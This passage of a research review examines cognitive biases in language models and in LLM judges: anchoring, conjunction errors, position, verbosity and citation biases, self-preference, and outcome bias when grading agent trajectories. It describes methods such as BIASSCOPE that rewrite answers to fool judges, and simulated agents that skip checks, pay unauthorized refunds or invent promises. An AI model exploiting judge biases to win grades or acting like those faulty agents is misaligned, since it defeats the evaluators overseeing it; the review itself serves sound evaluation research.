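| Qwen3 | 1.7 | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 16.1 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 16.1 | −0.1 |

Post-training raised the score of every Llama model and lowered the score of every Qwen model. It also changed the effect of size. The two largest Qwen3 models were the least consistent in their family before post-training but nearly consistent after it. The smallest of the four Llama models went from the least consistent to the most consistent. The untuned 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models gave usable answers only about 60 per cent of the time, so their scores are less certain. Within the same family, a study of only chat models could reach the opposite conclusion about size from a study of only untuned ones.

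Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, studied whether a bias corresponds to something identifiable inside a tuned model. They added a passage to each problem that either encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut, then trained a simple classifier to identify from the model's internal state which kind of passage the prompt contained. The classifier was right 97.8 per cent of the time on average, but the two kinds of passage also differ in wording, so it may have detected the wording instead.

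Changing the internal state gives better evidence. Huang and colleagues used the difference between the two kinds of state to steer models, which made biased answers 26 to 32 per cent less frequent. Llama's scores on 25 other benchmarks barely fell, whereas Qwen's fell by up to 19 points when the correction targeted judgment biases. This suggests that the bias was tied to useful abilities in Qwen. The study included no untuned models, so it can't show when in training these internal differences arose.

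### Do stronger models resist anchors?

The disagreement about anchoring comes partly from what researchers measured. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. In 60 of them, the model first answered whether a quantity was higher or lower than a given number (for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords) and then estimated the quantity. The other 40 began with a statement containing an irrelevant number, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114."

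Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the number produced a statistically significant change above a set size. The share of anchored questions ranged from 60.5 per cent in the smallest model to 22 per cent in Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model. The 11 models differ in size, developer, age and reasoning, so comparisons within a family say more about size:

| Smaller model, then larger | Anchored after a higher-or-lower question (%) | Anchored after an irrelevant number (%) |
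|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 and 7 billion | 50.0, 43.3 | 61.1, 35.0 |
| Llama, 1 and 8 billion | 47.7, 38.3 | 67.5, 29.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | 48.3, 36.7 | 20.0, 12.8 |

The larger model did better every time, but some of the gaps are less convincing than they look. The published percentages imply that the smallest Qwen model had only two usable questions of the higher-or-lower kind. With the irrelevant numbers, Huang and colleagues measured how much the answer changed in either direction:

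R = mean of |answer with the number − answer without it| / |answer without it|

A model whose answers vary widely from run to run gets a high R even if the number barely influences them. The significance test only partly guards against this, because a small but reliable shift can pass it even when most of R comes from random variation. Small and large models differ most on this measure.

Differences in what models know also complicate the comparison, since a model that knows how many fjords Norway has doesn't need to guess. Huang and colleagues tried to choose unfamiliar facts, but a fact unfamiliar to one model may be known to another. Jhang, who took 30 of 50 anchoring questions from SynAnchors, notes that a model that knows the exact answer may reasonably ignore both anchors. Newer models may therefore look resistant to anchors partly because they know more.

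In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, the preprint of the article that Jhang cites, Lou and Sun (2024) reach the opposite conclusion, that stronger models are more consistently biased. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions from a forecasting game, each with a low or a high hint, and ran every prompt 30 times. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa, and the hint said that another player had predicted either 60°F or 76°F. The answers moved in the direction of the hints in all but 11 of 162 comparisons, excluding eight questions whose background information was irrelevant. Nine of the 11 exceptions came from GPT-3.5, and Lou and Sun suggest that its answers were simply noisier.

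GPT-4 and GPT-4o shifted more reliably than GPT-3.5, but the stronger models in both studies tended to shift by smaller amounts. On 29 of the 42 questions with factual hints, GPT-3.5's average answer moved further in the direction of the hints than GPT-4's. On average, GPT-4 moved by about 0.45 of the distance between the two hints, compared with 0.61 for people. The two studies' results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest.

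Many of Lou and Sun's hints were also real evidence. Last week's lowest share price is some guide to next week's price, and another player's forecast may deserve some weight. On two of the 12 questions that included such a forecast, both GPT-4's and GPT-4o's answers moved by exactly the difference between the low and high forecasts. That is too much trust in one forecaster, but ignoring the forecast would also be wrong.

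### Calculation and evaluation

The claim that bias declines with capability is strongest for questions with a calculable answer, such as the bat problem and tests for the conjunction error. Jhang, Imannezhad and colleagues (2026) found the conjunction error in 18.8 per cent of GPT-5's judgments and 58.5 per cent of people's. GPT-3.5 had made the error in nearly every run of the café problem, though that test used different material. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that larger models' probabilities were more consistent with one another.

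Cho and Koshiyama likewise found conjunction errors in at most 10 per cent of tests on five models, including Claude Opus 4.6. In their main experiment, the skew disappeared in every model when the prompt stated the probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25 per cent.

The improvement is limited even where there is a clear rule. In another of Cho and Koshiyama's tests, models should have given an outcome a higher probability when the evidence for it was stronger and a lower one when the evidence against it was stronger. The same five models broke this rule in 27 to 47 per cent of cases. Textbooks discuss the conjunction error far more often than this one, so familiarity may explain part of the difference.

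A more accurate model isn't necessarily less biased. In Itzhak and colleagues' earlier study, successive versions of GPT-3 became both more accurate and more biased on the logical arguments. GPT-4 was more accurate and less biased than the tuned versions, but it still showed belief bias. Its training had included mathematics problems, which may have helped.

Results are less consistent when a question asks for a preference or an evaluation. Given one example of the answer format, GPT-4 showed a weaker certainty effect than davinci-003 (0.20 compared with 0.43) but a much stronger decoy effect for the more expensive product (0.38 compared with 0.00). Tang and Kejriwal report similarly mixed results from Chen and colleagues' experiments, in which GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 but also more biased in several contexts. GPT-5.2's smaller order effect shows that evaluations can become less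 biased from one model to the next, but three DeepSeek models, from V3-0324 to V4-Flash, all showed outcome bias when acting as digital twins.

These comparisons use different models and tasks, so they can't establish that evaluation itself causes the difference. Researchers could test this more directly with the heart operation by asking models of several sizes, before and after post-training, to calculate the operation's average effect on life expectancy and to rate the physician's decision. The calculation has the same answer whether or not the patient survives, but a model that gets it right every time could still rate the physician lower after a death.

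## Biases measured in models that grade text

No formula gives the right verdict when an LLM judge compares two essays, much as none does when a model rates the physician's decision. Researchers test such judges by changing an irrelevant detail and asking for a new verdict, a method called perturbation.

### Changing one thing and asking again

The simplest change is to swap the order of the two answers. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders. It prefers the same answer both times in 70 pairs, whichever answer comes first in 25, and whichever comes second in 5. The judge is consistent in 70 per cent of pairs, and its net preference for the first position is 25 − 5 = 20 percentage points.

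The two figures measure different faults, and inconsistency alone doesn't show a bias. If a judge saw each pair in both orders and chose by coin toss, it would pick the answer shown first both times in about 25 per cent of pairs and the answer shown second both times in another 25 per cent. It would be consistent in only 50 per cent of pairs, but it would favour neither position.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, define two measures that work for any kind of change:

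robustness rate (RR) = share of verdicts that stay the same after the change

consistency rate (CR) = share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge reads the unchanged prompt again

In these terms, the 70 per cent in the example is the robustness rate for a change of order. The consistency rate shows how much the judge varies when nothing has changed, and Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract one from the other to get what they call the excess:

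E = CR − RR

Results for Tev1 4B and Solar Decide show why a test of answer order should also measure how often a model repeats its verdict on an identical prompt. Both models kept 76 per cent of their verdicts when the answers swapped places. But when given the same prompt twice, Tev1 repeated all its verdicts, while Solar repeated only 91 per cent. The swap therefore changed 24 verdicts in 100 for Tev1 and 15 in 100 for Solar, beyond the changes seen when the prompt was simply repeated.

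The excess can understate the effect of a perturbation, because a random change sometimes undoes that effect. If a judge changes 10 verdicts in 100 at random and a perturbation independently changes 20, 26 verdicts will differ and the excess will be 16 rather than 20. Lukassen and colleagues accept this error because it never overstates the effect. They call a result a bias only if the whole 95 per cent interval for the excess lies above 5 verdicts in 100.

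These tests assume that the change being tested is irrelevant to the quality of the answer. Ye and colleagues require that a perturbation not affect an answer's correctness and that it preserve the meaning as far as possible. Swapping the order of the answers clearly meets that requirement, but having a language model rewrite an answer may not, because the rewrite could make it less clear as well as longer or angrier.

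The table defines five of the biases that researchers test most often.

| Bias | The judge favours an answer because | Usual change |
|---|---|---|
| Position | it comes first, or second | swap the two answers |
| Verbosity | it is longer, though no better | pad one answer |
| Authority | it appeals to an authority | add an invented citation to one answer |
| Bandwagon | most people are said to prefer it | add a sentence such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better" |
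| Self-preference | the judge wrote it | compare the judge's own answers with other models' |

### Namesakes in psychology

Several of these names come from psychology, and Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested whether people show the same patterns. In their benchmark, CoBBLEr, 16 models each answered the same 50 questions and then judged the answers in pairs. Each model usually judged 5,250 pairs, each in both orders. People recruited online judged 750 pairs for each of four biases.

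The table gives percentages for people and four of the models. The first column is the share of pairs in which the respondent chose the answer in the respondent's favoured position, first or second, in both orders. The last column shows how often respondents chose an answer after reading an irrelevant statement about the system that wrote it, such as that the system likes oranges and apples.

| Respondent | Same position both times | Chose the longer answer | Followed a claimed majority | Followed an irrelevant remark |
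|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| People | 20 | 52 | 47 | 35 |
| GPT-4 | 17 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 38 | 63 | 86 | 6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 32 | 53 | 81 | 78 |
| Alpaca 13B | 82 | 47 | 75 | 81 |

Bandwagon bias has the closest human counterpart. People followed the claimed majority nearly twice as often as expected by chance, and ten of the 16 models did so in more than 70 per cent of comparisons. Koo and colleagues conclude that most models exaggerate human biases, but their direct comparison was with Vicuna, one of the more suggestible models. GPT-4, the strongest judge of 2023, was already less affected than people by majorities and irrelevant remarks, so the conclusion did not hold for it.

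Position bias also has a human counterpart, since people who read the Polish criminal cases gave more weight to whatever evidence came last. CoBBLEr doesn't establish that people favour a position when they compare answers. Their 20 per cent is below the 25 per cent expected from random choice, but they could still have a lean. The judge in the worked example picked the first answer both times in exactly 25 per cent of pairs and had a lean of 20 points. Calculating the human lean also requires knowing how often people chose the other position, which the published comparison leaves out. GPT-4 chose the other position 6 per cent of the time, so its lean was 11 points.

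Verbosity bias, the preference for longer answers, has only a weak parallel in human bias. Koo and colleagues call it "salience bias", but salience in psychology covers anything that stands out, and their human judges chose the longer answer just over half the time. Lukassen and colleagues cite other work which found that models prefer longer answers more than people do.

CoBBLEr doesn't test for authority bias. Guiming Chen and colleagues (2024) tested both people and models as judges in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, and according to Lukassen and colleagues, fake references and rich formatting swayed both. The human tendency to defer to authority therefore carries over to this setting. Some of that deference is reasonable, because a citation usually means somebody could check the claim. Judges err when they give credit for a source that they haven't seen and that may not exist.

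Self-preference in models resembles the human bias mostly in name. Koo and colleagues call it "egocentric bias", after research on people who think too highly of themselves or accept ideas more easily when they match their own. People usually know which work is theirs, but a model that reads an unlabelled answer in a new conversation has no record of having written it, so any preference must come from something in the text.

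The term "compassion fade" is the loosest borrowing from psychology, where it means that people feel less empathy as the number of identifiable victims grows. In tests of model judges, it means that verdicts change when the prompt names the models that wrote the answers instead of calling them "System Star" and "System Square". Koo and colleagues state that they changed the definition. Compassion fade in a judge is therefore not evidence about empathy or about whether models resemble people.

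### Twelve biases and six judges

Ye and colleagues built a larger set of tests called CALM, which covers 12 biases. They drew on two main sets of answer pairs. For each of 500 questions with a definite answer, mostly in mathematics and science, GPT-4-Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer that both reached the right result. Another 439 pairs came from user preference data on subjects from code to role play. A language model then made the changes that depended on an answer's content, such as padding it or inventing a citation, so the tests didn't need human graders.

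The study tested six models as judges at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that four of them kept on the second set of pairs.

| Judge | Same prompt again | Answers swapped | Claimed majority added | Invented citation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6 | 56.6 | 68.8 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6 | 81.8 | 63.8 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 |
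| Claude 3.5 | 91.5 | 83.2 | 61.0 | 86.5 |

No judge was the most reliable on every test. Claude 3.5 was the steadiest of the six when the answers were swapped and when a citation was added to one, but it was the most easily swayed by a claim that the majority preferred one answer. GPT-4-Turbo changed 14 per cent of its verdicts when nothing had changed (first column) and 18 per cent after a swap, so swapping added only about 4 points, compared with 34 for ChatGPT.

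Padding had less effect. On the mathematics and science questions, the judges kept 88 to 98 per cent of their verdicts when the worse answer became longer. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers in this set differ more clearly in quality, so an irrelevant change is less likely to change the verdict. But on the same set, the judges kept only 65 to 80 per cent of their verdicts when an answer was rewritten in an emotional tone.

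Like Jayarao and colleagues' consistency scores, a robustness rate doesn't show which way the verdicts changed, so a judge that favors answers with citations and one that penalizes them can have the same rate. CALM's published examples add the citation to the worse answer, where a judge that penalizes citations will keep choosing the better answer and score as perfectly robust. Lukassen and colleagues also found that most of the citations in the released data appeared to belong to other questions, so some verdicts may have changed because the citation was off-topic.

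### The same tests in October 2026

Lukassen and colleagues repeated nine of CALM's tests and ran three new ones. They added citations and padding to the better answer as well as the worse one, and included a neutral note as a control. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and five judges from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. In every prompt, they told the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants.

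The experiment also included eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer, here A or B, in a single pass and without writing any text. Most are language models that developers have retrained for this purpose. They are attractive as judges because they cost little. In this experiment, a typical language model from 2026 cost 37 times as much per verdict as a typed decision model and took six times as long.

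The table gives the excess for eight of the tests, in verdicts per 100.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| Majority claimed for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |
| Worse answer credited to a stronger model | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 21 |
| Worse answer padded | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
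| Better answer padded | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 | 8 to 18 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |

Position bias, the best known of these errors, has almost disappeared from the newest language models. The tendency to favor an answer that a majority is said to prefer, which CoBBLEr found in most 2023 models, has almost disappeared too. But averaged over all twelve tests, the typical 2026 judge still changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. The newer judges react less to an answer's position and claimed popularity, and more to how it is written.

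GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often when an invented citation was added to it, but GPT-4o and all the 2026 judges chose it less often. Their measured accuracy therefore depends on which answer has the citation. The typical 2026 judge picked the better answer in 67 per cent of pairs before a citation was added, 89 per cent when the worse answer had one, and 31 per cent when the better answer did. In a benchmark that added citations only to the worse answers, this bias would have looked like an improvement.

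The judges may not be wrong to mark down answers with fake references. One question asks for the last step in a list that runs from a bird hatching to its leaving the nest. In the invented citation, Nelson Mandela reflects on that answer in an interview. A careful human grader might also mark the answer down, since fabricating a source is a fault. Compared with people who are impressed by fake references, these judges show a reversed authority bias, but nobody has shown people these particular citations. Only a test with genuine sources could show whether the judges mark down bad evidence or references in general.

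The same doubt applies to emotional tone, which had the largest effect on most judges. When a rewrite made the better answer cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the typical 2026 judge's accuracy fell from 97 to 30 per cent, and the typical decision model's from 99 to 42. But the two answers in each pair were equally correct and differed mainly in clarity and coherence, which an emotional rewrite can easily reduce. If it does, the judge may be right to change its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues note that only rewrites that keep the clarity fixed could show how much of the effect is due to tone.

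In CALM, Ye and colleagues also found that a note about an assistant's supposed identity, such as "female" or "refugee", changed many verdicts. The new experiment included a neutral control, a note saying that the assistant was a software engineer, which changed about as many verdicts as the notes about social groups. The changes therefore came from the presence of a note. This doesn't show that the judges treat those groups fairly, because identity seldom appears in real text as a single added sentence.

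### What decision models add

The eight typed decision models were more biased than the language models of 2026. Each decision model failed three to eight of the twelve tests, while each language model failed three to five, and all eight decision models had a position bias. Retraining a model to make decisions may introduce some of this bias. Perplexity and Cloudflare each built a decision model on Qwen3.8-27B. After reading about a majority opinion, the original Qwen model changed 6 more verdicts in 100 than expected by chance, and the two decision models changed 26 and 27 more. However, the original model wrote a short explanation before its verdict and the decision models did not, which could be the cause instead.

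Decision models also return probabilities, which help identify the verdicts most likely to be reversed by an irrelevant change. In most tests, such a change reversed 30 per cent of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 per cent of those above 0.9. A user could therefore pass the uncertain cases to a second judge. This would not catch the reversals caused by an emotional tone or a citation on the better answer, because these changes reversed confident verdicts too.

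Asking the judge about each pair in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes position bias, because each answer appears once in each position. This doubles the cost, which is tolerable because the judge is so cheap to run.

Under perturbations of position, claimed majorities, tone and citations, the typical decision model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 10 points on about a fifth of the prompts. Such shifts do not affect a ranking based on wins and losses, but they do change the reward if a developer uses the probability to train another model.

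Decision models and language models also tended to reverse their verdicts on the same prompts. When one kind of judge reversed its verdict, the other did so 27 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when the first did not. The tests therefore partly measure properties of the prompts. Either the pairs are too close for any judge to rank reliably, or the rewrites changed something that mattered. A panel of several judges therefore offers less protection than it seems to, because the same prompts may mislead all of them.

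### Searching for biases without a list

CALM and CoBBLEr can find only the biases their designers thought of. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *BIASSCOPE*. They began with seven known biases and used a large "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, to rewrite the worse answer in each pair to appeal to a judge with one of those biases. A smaller model then judged the pairs and explained its verdicts. When it chose the wrong answer, they had it explain its reasoning at greater length, and the teacher model searched the explanations for signs of new biases. They tested each candidate bias on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with objectively correct labels, and added those that passed to the list for the next round.

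The method identified between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven open models, including preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that match the source's wording exactly. Rewriting the worse answers to exploit these biases raised the models' average error rate on JudgeBench by 6.9 percentage points, from about 42 to 49 per cent. The error rate rose most in mathematics, by 11.1 points, although the models had made the fewest errors there before the rewriting.

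The number of biases is less reliable than the general result. A candidate bias passed if it raised the error rate by any amount, so one with no real effect would pass about half the time. The reported increase in error rate is probably too high, because it was measured on the same test set that was used to select the successful candidates. Lai and colleagues did check that longer or altered answers don't explain the effect. They also report that further training on examples of the discovered biases reduced the bias in the models' judgments, which would be surprising if all the biases were noise.

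They used the method to build JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version of the test. Four of the five powerful models they tried on it did no better than guessing. This shows that someone who sets out to fool a strong judge can often succeed. It does not measure how often such a judge errs in ordinary grading, where nobody has rewritten the worse answer to make it attractive.

### Does a judge favour its own answers?

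Self-preference is harder to test than the other biases because there is no irrelevant detail to add or remove. In CoBBLEr, GPT-4 preferred its own answers in 78 per cent of comparisons when neutral labels hid which model wrote each answer. But GPT-4 was the strongest model in the group, so many of those verdicts may have been correct. When the prompt gave the models' real names, the figure fell to 6 per cent, which is hard to explain if GPT-4 favoured answers because they were its own.

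Ye and colleagues tried to allow for quality by comparing the score a judge gives its own answers with the score other models give the same answers:

error = |1 − own score / others' score|

Qwen2 gave its own answers an average of 7.64 out of 10, and the other models gave them 6.58, an error of 16 per cent. ChatGPT gave its own answers 5.21, and the others gave them 5.72, an error of 9 per cent. The formula ignores the sign of the difference, so it can't distinguish a model that favours its own answers from one that, like ChatGPT, scores them lower than other models do.

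Later researchers used questions with a known answer and counted only the cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the competing answer was right. In these cases, a judge that votes for its own answer can't be doing so because that answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that this method selects questions the judge couldn't answer. The judge may therefore vote for a wrong answer, whoever wrote it, because the question is too hard for the judge.

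They proposed a baseline in January 2026 that separates the two explanations:

1. Take a question that the judge answered wrongly and another model answered correctly. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over the correct one.
2. Find a third model that also answered the question wrongly. Record the probability that the judge votes for that model's wrong answer over the same correct one.
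3. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the difference over all such questions.

Only a positive average counts as self-preference, because in the second comparison the judge has no answer of its own to favour. The table shows some results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer (%) | Votes for another model's wrong answer (%) | Difference (points) |
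|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5 | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 43.2 | 42.3 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9 | 51.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8 | 42.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0 | 47.1 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6 | 50.5 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |

Roytburg and colleagues tested for self-preference by comparing how often a model votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for other models' wrong answers. Across 16 models, nine data sets and 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline, and about half of the individual results remained statistically significant. Gemma-2-27B, for example, voted for its own wrong answers 43 per cent of the time, which earlier studies would have recorded as a strong self-preference, but it voted for other models' wrong answers almost as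 often. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged summaries of news articles, they were about 20 percentage points less likely to vote for their own inferior summary than for another model's.

The average is small, but there are real differences between models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the difference on MMLU grows steadily with size, reaching 19 points in the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters. That figure is based on only 50 questions, because larger models get fewer questions wrong, but it is too large to put down to chance.

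The baseline is fair only if the third model's wrong answer is about as plausible as the judge's own. If it were more obviously wrong, the judge would have good reason to avoid it, and the difference would look like self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where both models had given the same wrong answer, and then using only models of similar overall accuracy. The results agreed with the main ones but had wider margins of error. On open-ended tasks such as summarizing, other language models decided which answer was worse, so those labels may contain biases of their own.

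The remaining self-preference doesn't prove that a judge recognizes its own writing. A model may rate explanations in its own style as more convincing, and would then favour any author who wrote the same way. Roytburg and colleagues also say the remaining preference could have causes they did not test.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If a judge favours its own work, developers can fix this by using a different model of the same ability as the judge, as Ye and colleagues recommend. If the judge can't solve the question, replacing it helps only if the new judge can. For most of the models in this experiment, inability to solve the question was a much larger problem than self-preference, so changing judges only to avoid self-preference may leave most of the errors in place.

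## Judging reasoning and agents when the result is known

An LLM judge usually knows how the work it grades turned out, because it can see the final answer or has read that the task failed. Suppose an AI support agent must check that a customer is eligible before paying a refund. If the agent skips the check and the customer happens to be eligible, a judge that approves the run because the refund was correct shows outcome bias. So does a judge that faults the agent's decision when the agent did everything right but the payment service broke down. But if the customer receives the wrong amount because the agent misread the policy, a judge can properly use that result as evidence of where to look and trace the error back to the misreading.

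A judge that misses a fault in the process might have missed it whatever the result. To show that the result made the difference, researchers have to change the result while keeping the process fixed. Most tests of judges instead add faults to the process and keep the result the same.

### Wrong reasoning, right answer

CALM tests for what Ye and colleagues call fallacy oversight, in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at the final answer. They took CALM's mathematics and science pairs, in which both answers are correct, and had GPT-4-Turbo put errors into the reasoning of one answer while keeping its conclusion.

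The six judges from 2024 kept 91.7 to 98.5 per cent of their verdicts, and Ye and colleagues count a kept verdict as robust. In their published example, the flaw is in the worse answer, so keeping the verdict is correct. But a judge that missed the flaw would also keep its verdict, so a high rate doesn't show that the judge checked the reasoning.

Lukassen and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026 with CALM's rewrites. They treated the ruined answer as the originally better one, so they counted a judge as correct when it switched to the other answer. Their figures therefore can't be compared with CALM's. The typical typed decision model lowered its probability for the ruined answer by 83 points on average. Its average probability for that answer must have been at least 83 per cent before the change and at most 17 per cent afterwards, so the correct conclusion did not stop it from marking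 down the bad reasoning.

The reasoning was very bad, however. One question asks for the price of a pen when a book costs $4, a magazine costs half as much as the book, and the pen costs $1 less than the magazine. The ruined solution divides by the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale, subtracts the square root of a dragon's scale and arrives at the correct answer, $1. A judge could reject this for its style alone. A solution with two small arithmetic errors that cancel out would be a harder test.

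Models may well miss subtler flaws. Ye and colleagues also asked two models to identify which bias a judging prompt contained. GPT-4-Turbo identified fallacy oversight in 52 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 in 46 per cent, while both recognized padding at least 90 per cent of the time. They rarely answered that there was no bias, so most of their errors came from naming the wrong one.

Every final answer in the test was right, so the test can't show whether a right answer makes judges more lenient. To find out, researchers could attach a right or a wrong final answer to the same flawed reasoning and ask the judge to grade only the reasoning.

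### Faults that leave the reply unchanged

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested judges on trajectories, the recorded sequences of an agent's steps. The trajectories came from a simulated support desk with seven tools and a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, pay the refund or pass the case on, and reply. A fixed script produced correct runs. To create each faulty run, a program made one change to a correct run and replayed it, so Mohammadi knew which runs contained a fault and where. The test set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault.

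Four of the fault types leave the final reply unchanged. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, acting as a judge that was given only the customer's request and the reply, still flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of those faults, depending on the type. It can't have detected any of them, because its input was the same as for the clean runs, and it flagged correct replies at the same rate.

Recall, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, therefore overstates detection. Mohammadi corrects for this by pairing each faulty run with the clean run from which the program made it:

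Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

If a judge flags 60 of 100 faulty runs and 60 of their originals, its recall is 60 per cent and Δ is zero. For the judge that saw only the reply, Δ was zero on all four types.

Subtracting the judge's overall false-alarm rate from its recall would not have been enough, because the rate varied with how the run ended. The judge flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs. It flagged 13 of the 17 (76 per cent) that ended in a full-price refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent passed the case on because the return window had closed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Some faults can occur only where a refund is due, so the judge would have had high recall on them even without detecting them. Subtracting 33 points from the highest recall, 76 per cent, would still leave 43 points of apparent detection.

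Pairing also changes the apparent evidence of outcome bias, the tendency to excuse a bad process when the result is good. The same judge flagged 84 per cent of the faults that spoiled the customer's result and 45 per cent of those that didn't. After pairing, these figures fall to 39 and 5 points, and both come entirely from the two fault types that change the reply. Stopping before the job is done always spoils the result, while adding an invented promise never does, so the remaining gap could reflect the kind of fault rather than the result.

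The clearest evidence on outcome bias comes from giving the same Qwen model the whole trajectory and telling it to check each step. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. In 125 of the 200, the customer still got the right outcome, so a good result did not lead this judge to excuse a bad process. (With only 100 clean runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent.)

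In a later run, Mohammadi gave the model every step but told it to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. The table shows how many faults the model flagged under each instruction.

| Fault | Check each step | Judge the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Refund without the eligibility check | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Refund of an unauthorized amount | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Policy looked up for an invented product | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
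| Order looked up again instead of the policy | 50 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

The model flagged none of the clean originals in either case. Under the second instruction it missed some faults that it could detect, but this was partly because it followed the prompt. A developer who asks a judge whether the customer got a good answer shouldn't expect it to check the procedure as well.

The judge model checked every step the agent took but still missed most of the promises the agent invented in its replies. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure and then added one of four invented promises. The judge flagged a voucher offer in all 8 runs that included it, but caught the other three promises in only 1 of 42 runs.

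High recall can be misleading. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had the highest recall in the study, at 99 per cent, because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its Δ was about zero.

Mohammadi used one simulated support desk, two small models and inserted faults. Inserted faults may be easier to spot than the mistakes agents make on their own. When Qwen itself ran the desk for 60 episodes, an automatic checker found 13 failures, and in each one Qwen had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of them, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that the program had inserted.

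### Lessons from unlucky runs

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) kept the decision fixed and varied the result. The experiment concerns agents that write lessons after each run and read them before the next. A lesson written after an unlucky failure could lead the agent to abandon a good choice.

Nakayashiki created 256 routine tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two tools that differed only in how often they had worked. In one example, the first tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the second in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the first tool's success rate only from 84.2 to 83.8 per cent, still far above the second tool's 60.4. The experiment then went as follows:

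1. A model read a scripted run in which an agent chose the better tool, which either worked or failed with a temporary error.
2. The model wrote a lesson from that run. Its instructions came from ReasoningBank, a published memory system that uses one instruction after successes and another after failures.
3. In a new conversation, the same model read both tools' records, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first. The memory item was the lesson or, for comparison, an irrelevant fact about the task.

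Nakayashiki registered the analysis in advance and collected 90,084 valid answers from 11 models, including those in the parallel tests described below. The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool.

| Previous run of the better tool | With the lesson (%) | With an irrelevant fact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Failed | 11.6 | 0.4 |

The main measure compares the effect of the failure with and without the lesson:

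(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The 95 per cent interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6. News of the failure and the lesson each had little effect on the models' choices when given alone. When a model read a lesson written after a failure but was told that the previous run had succeeded, it chose the worse tool 0.2 per cent of the time.

Whether switching tools was a mistake depends on the task. In half the tasks, failures were independent one-off events according to the record, so switching was clearly wrong. The effect in those tasks was 4.2 points. It was 18.1 points in the other half, where the record didn't include this information. Switching is easier to defend there, because a recent failure might mean that the tool was still broken. But the lesson contained no new information about the tools, so models that read the irrelevant fact instead had the same reason to switch,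 and they almost never did.

In a parallel test, the scripted agent chose the worse tool and either succeeded by luck or failed. Lessons written after the lucky success had almost no effect (0.2 points). One possible reason for the difference is that, after a failure, ReasoningBank instructs the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it. This instruction assumes that something was wrong with the run. Nakayashiki therefore tried two changes. The first added a note telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand. The second used one instruction for all runs, whether they succeeded or failed, and let the model say that nothing needed to change.

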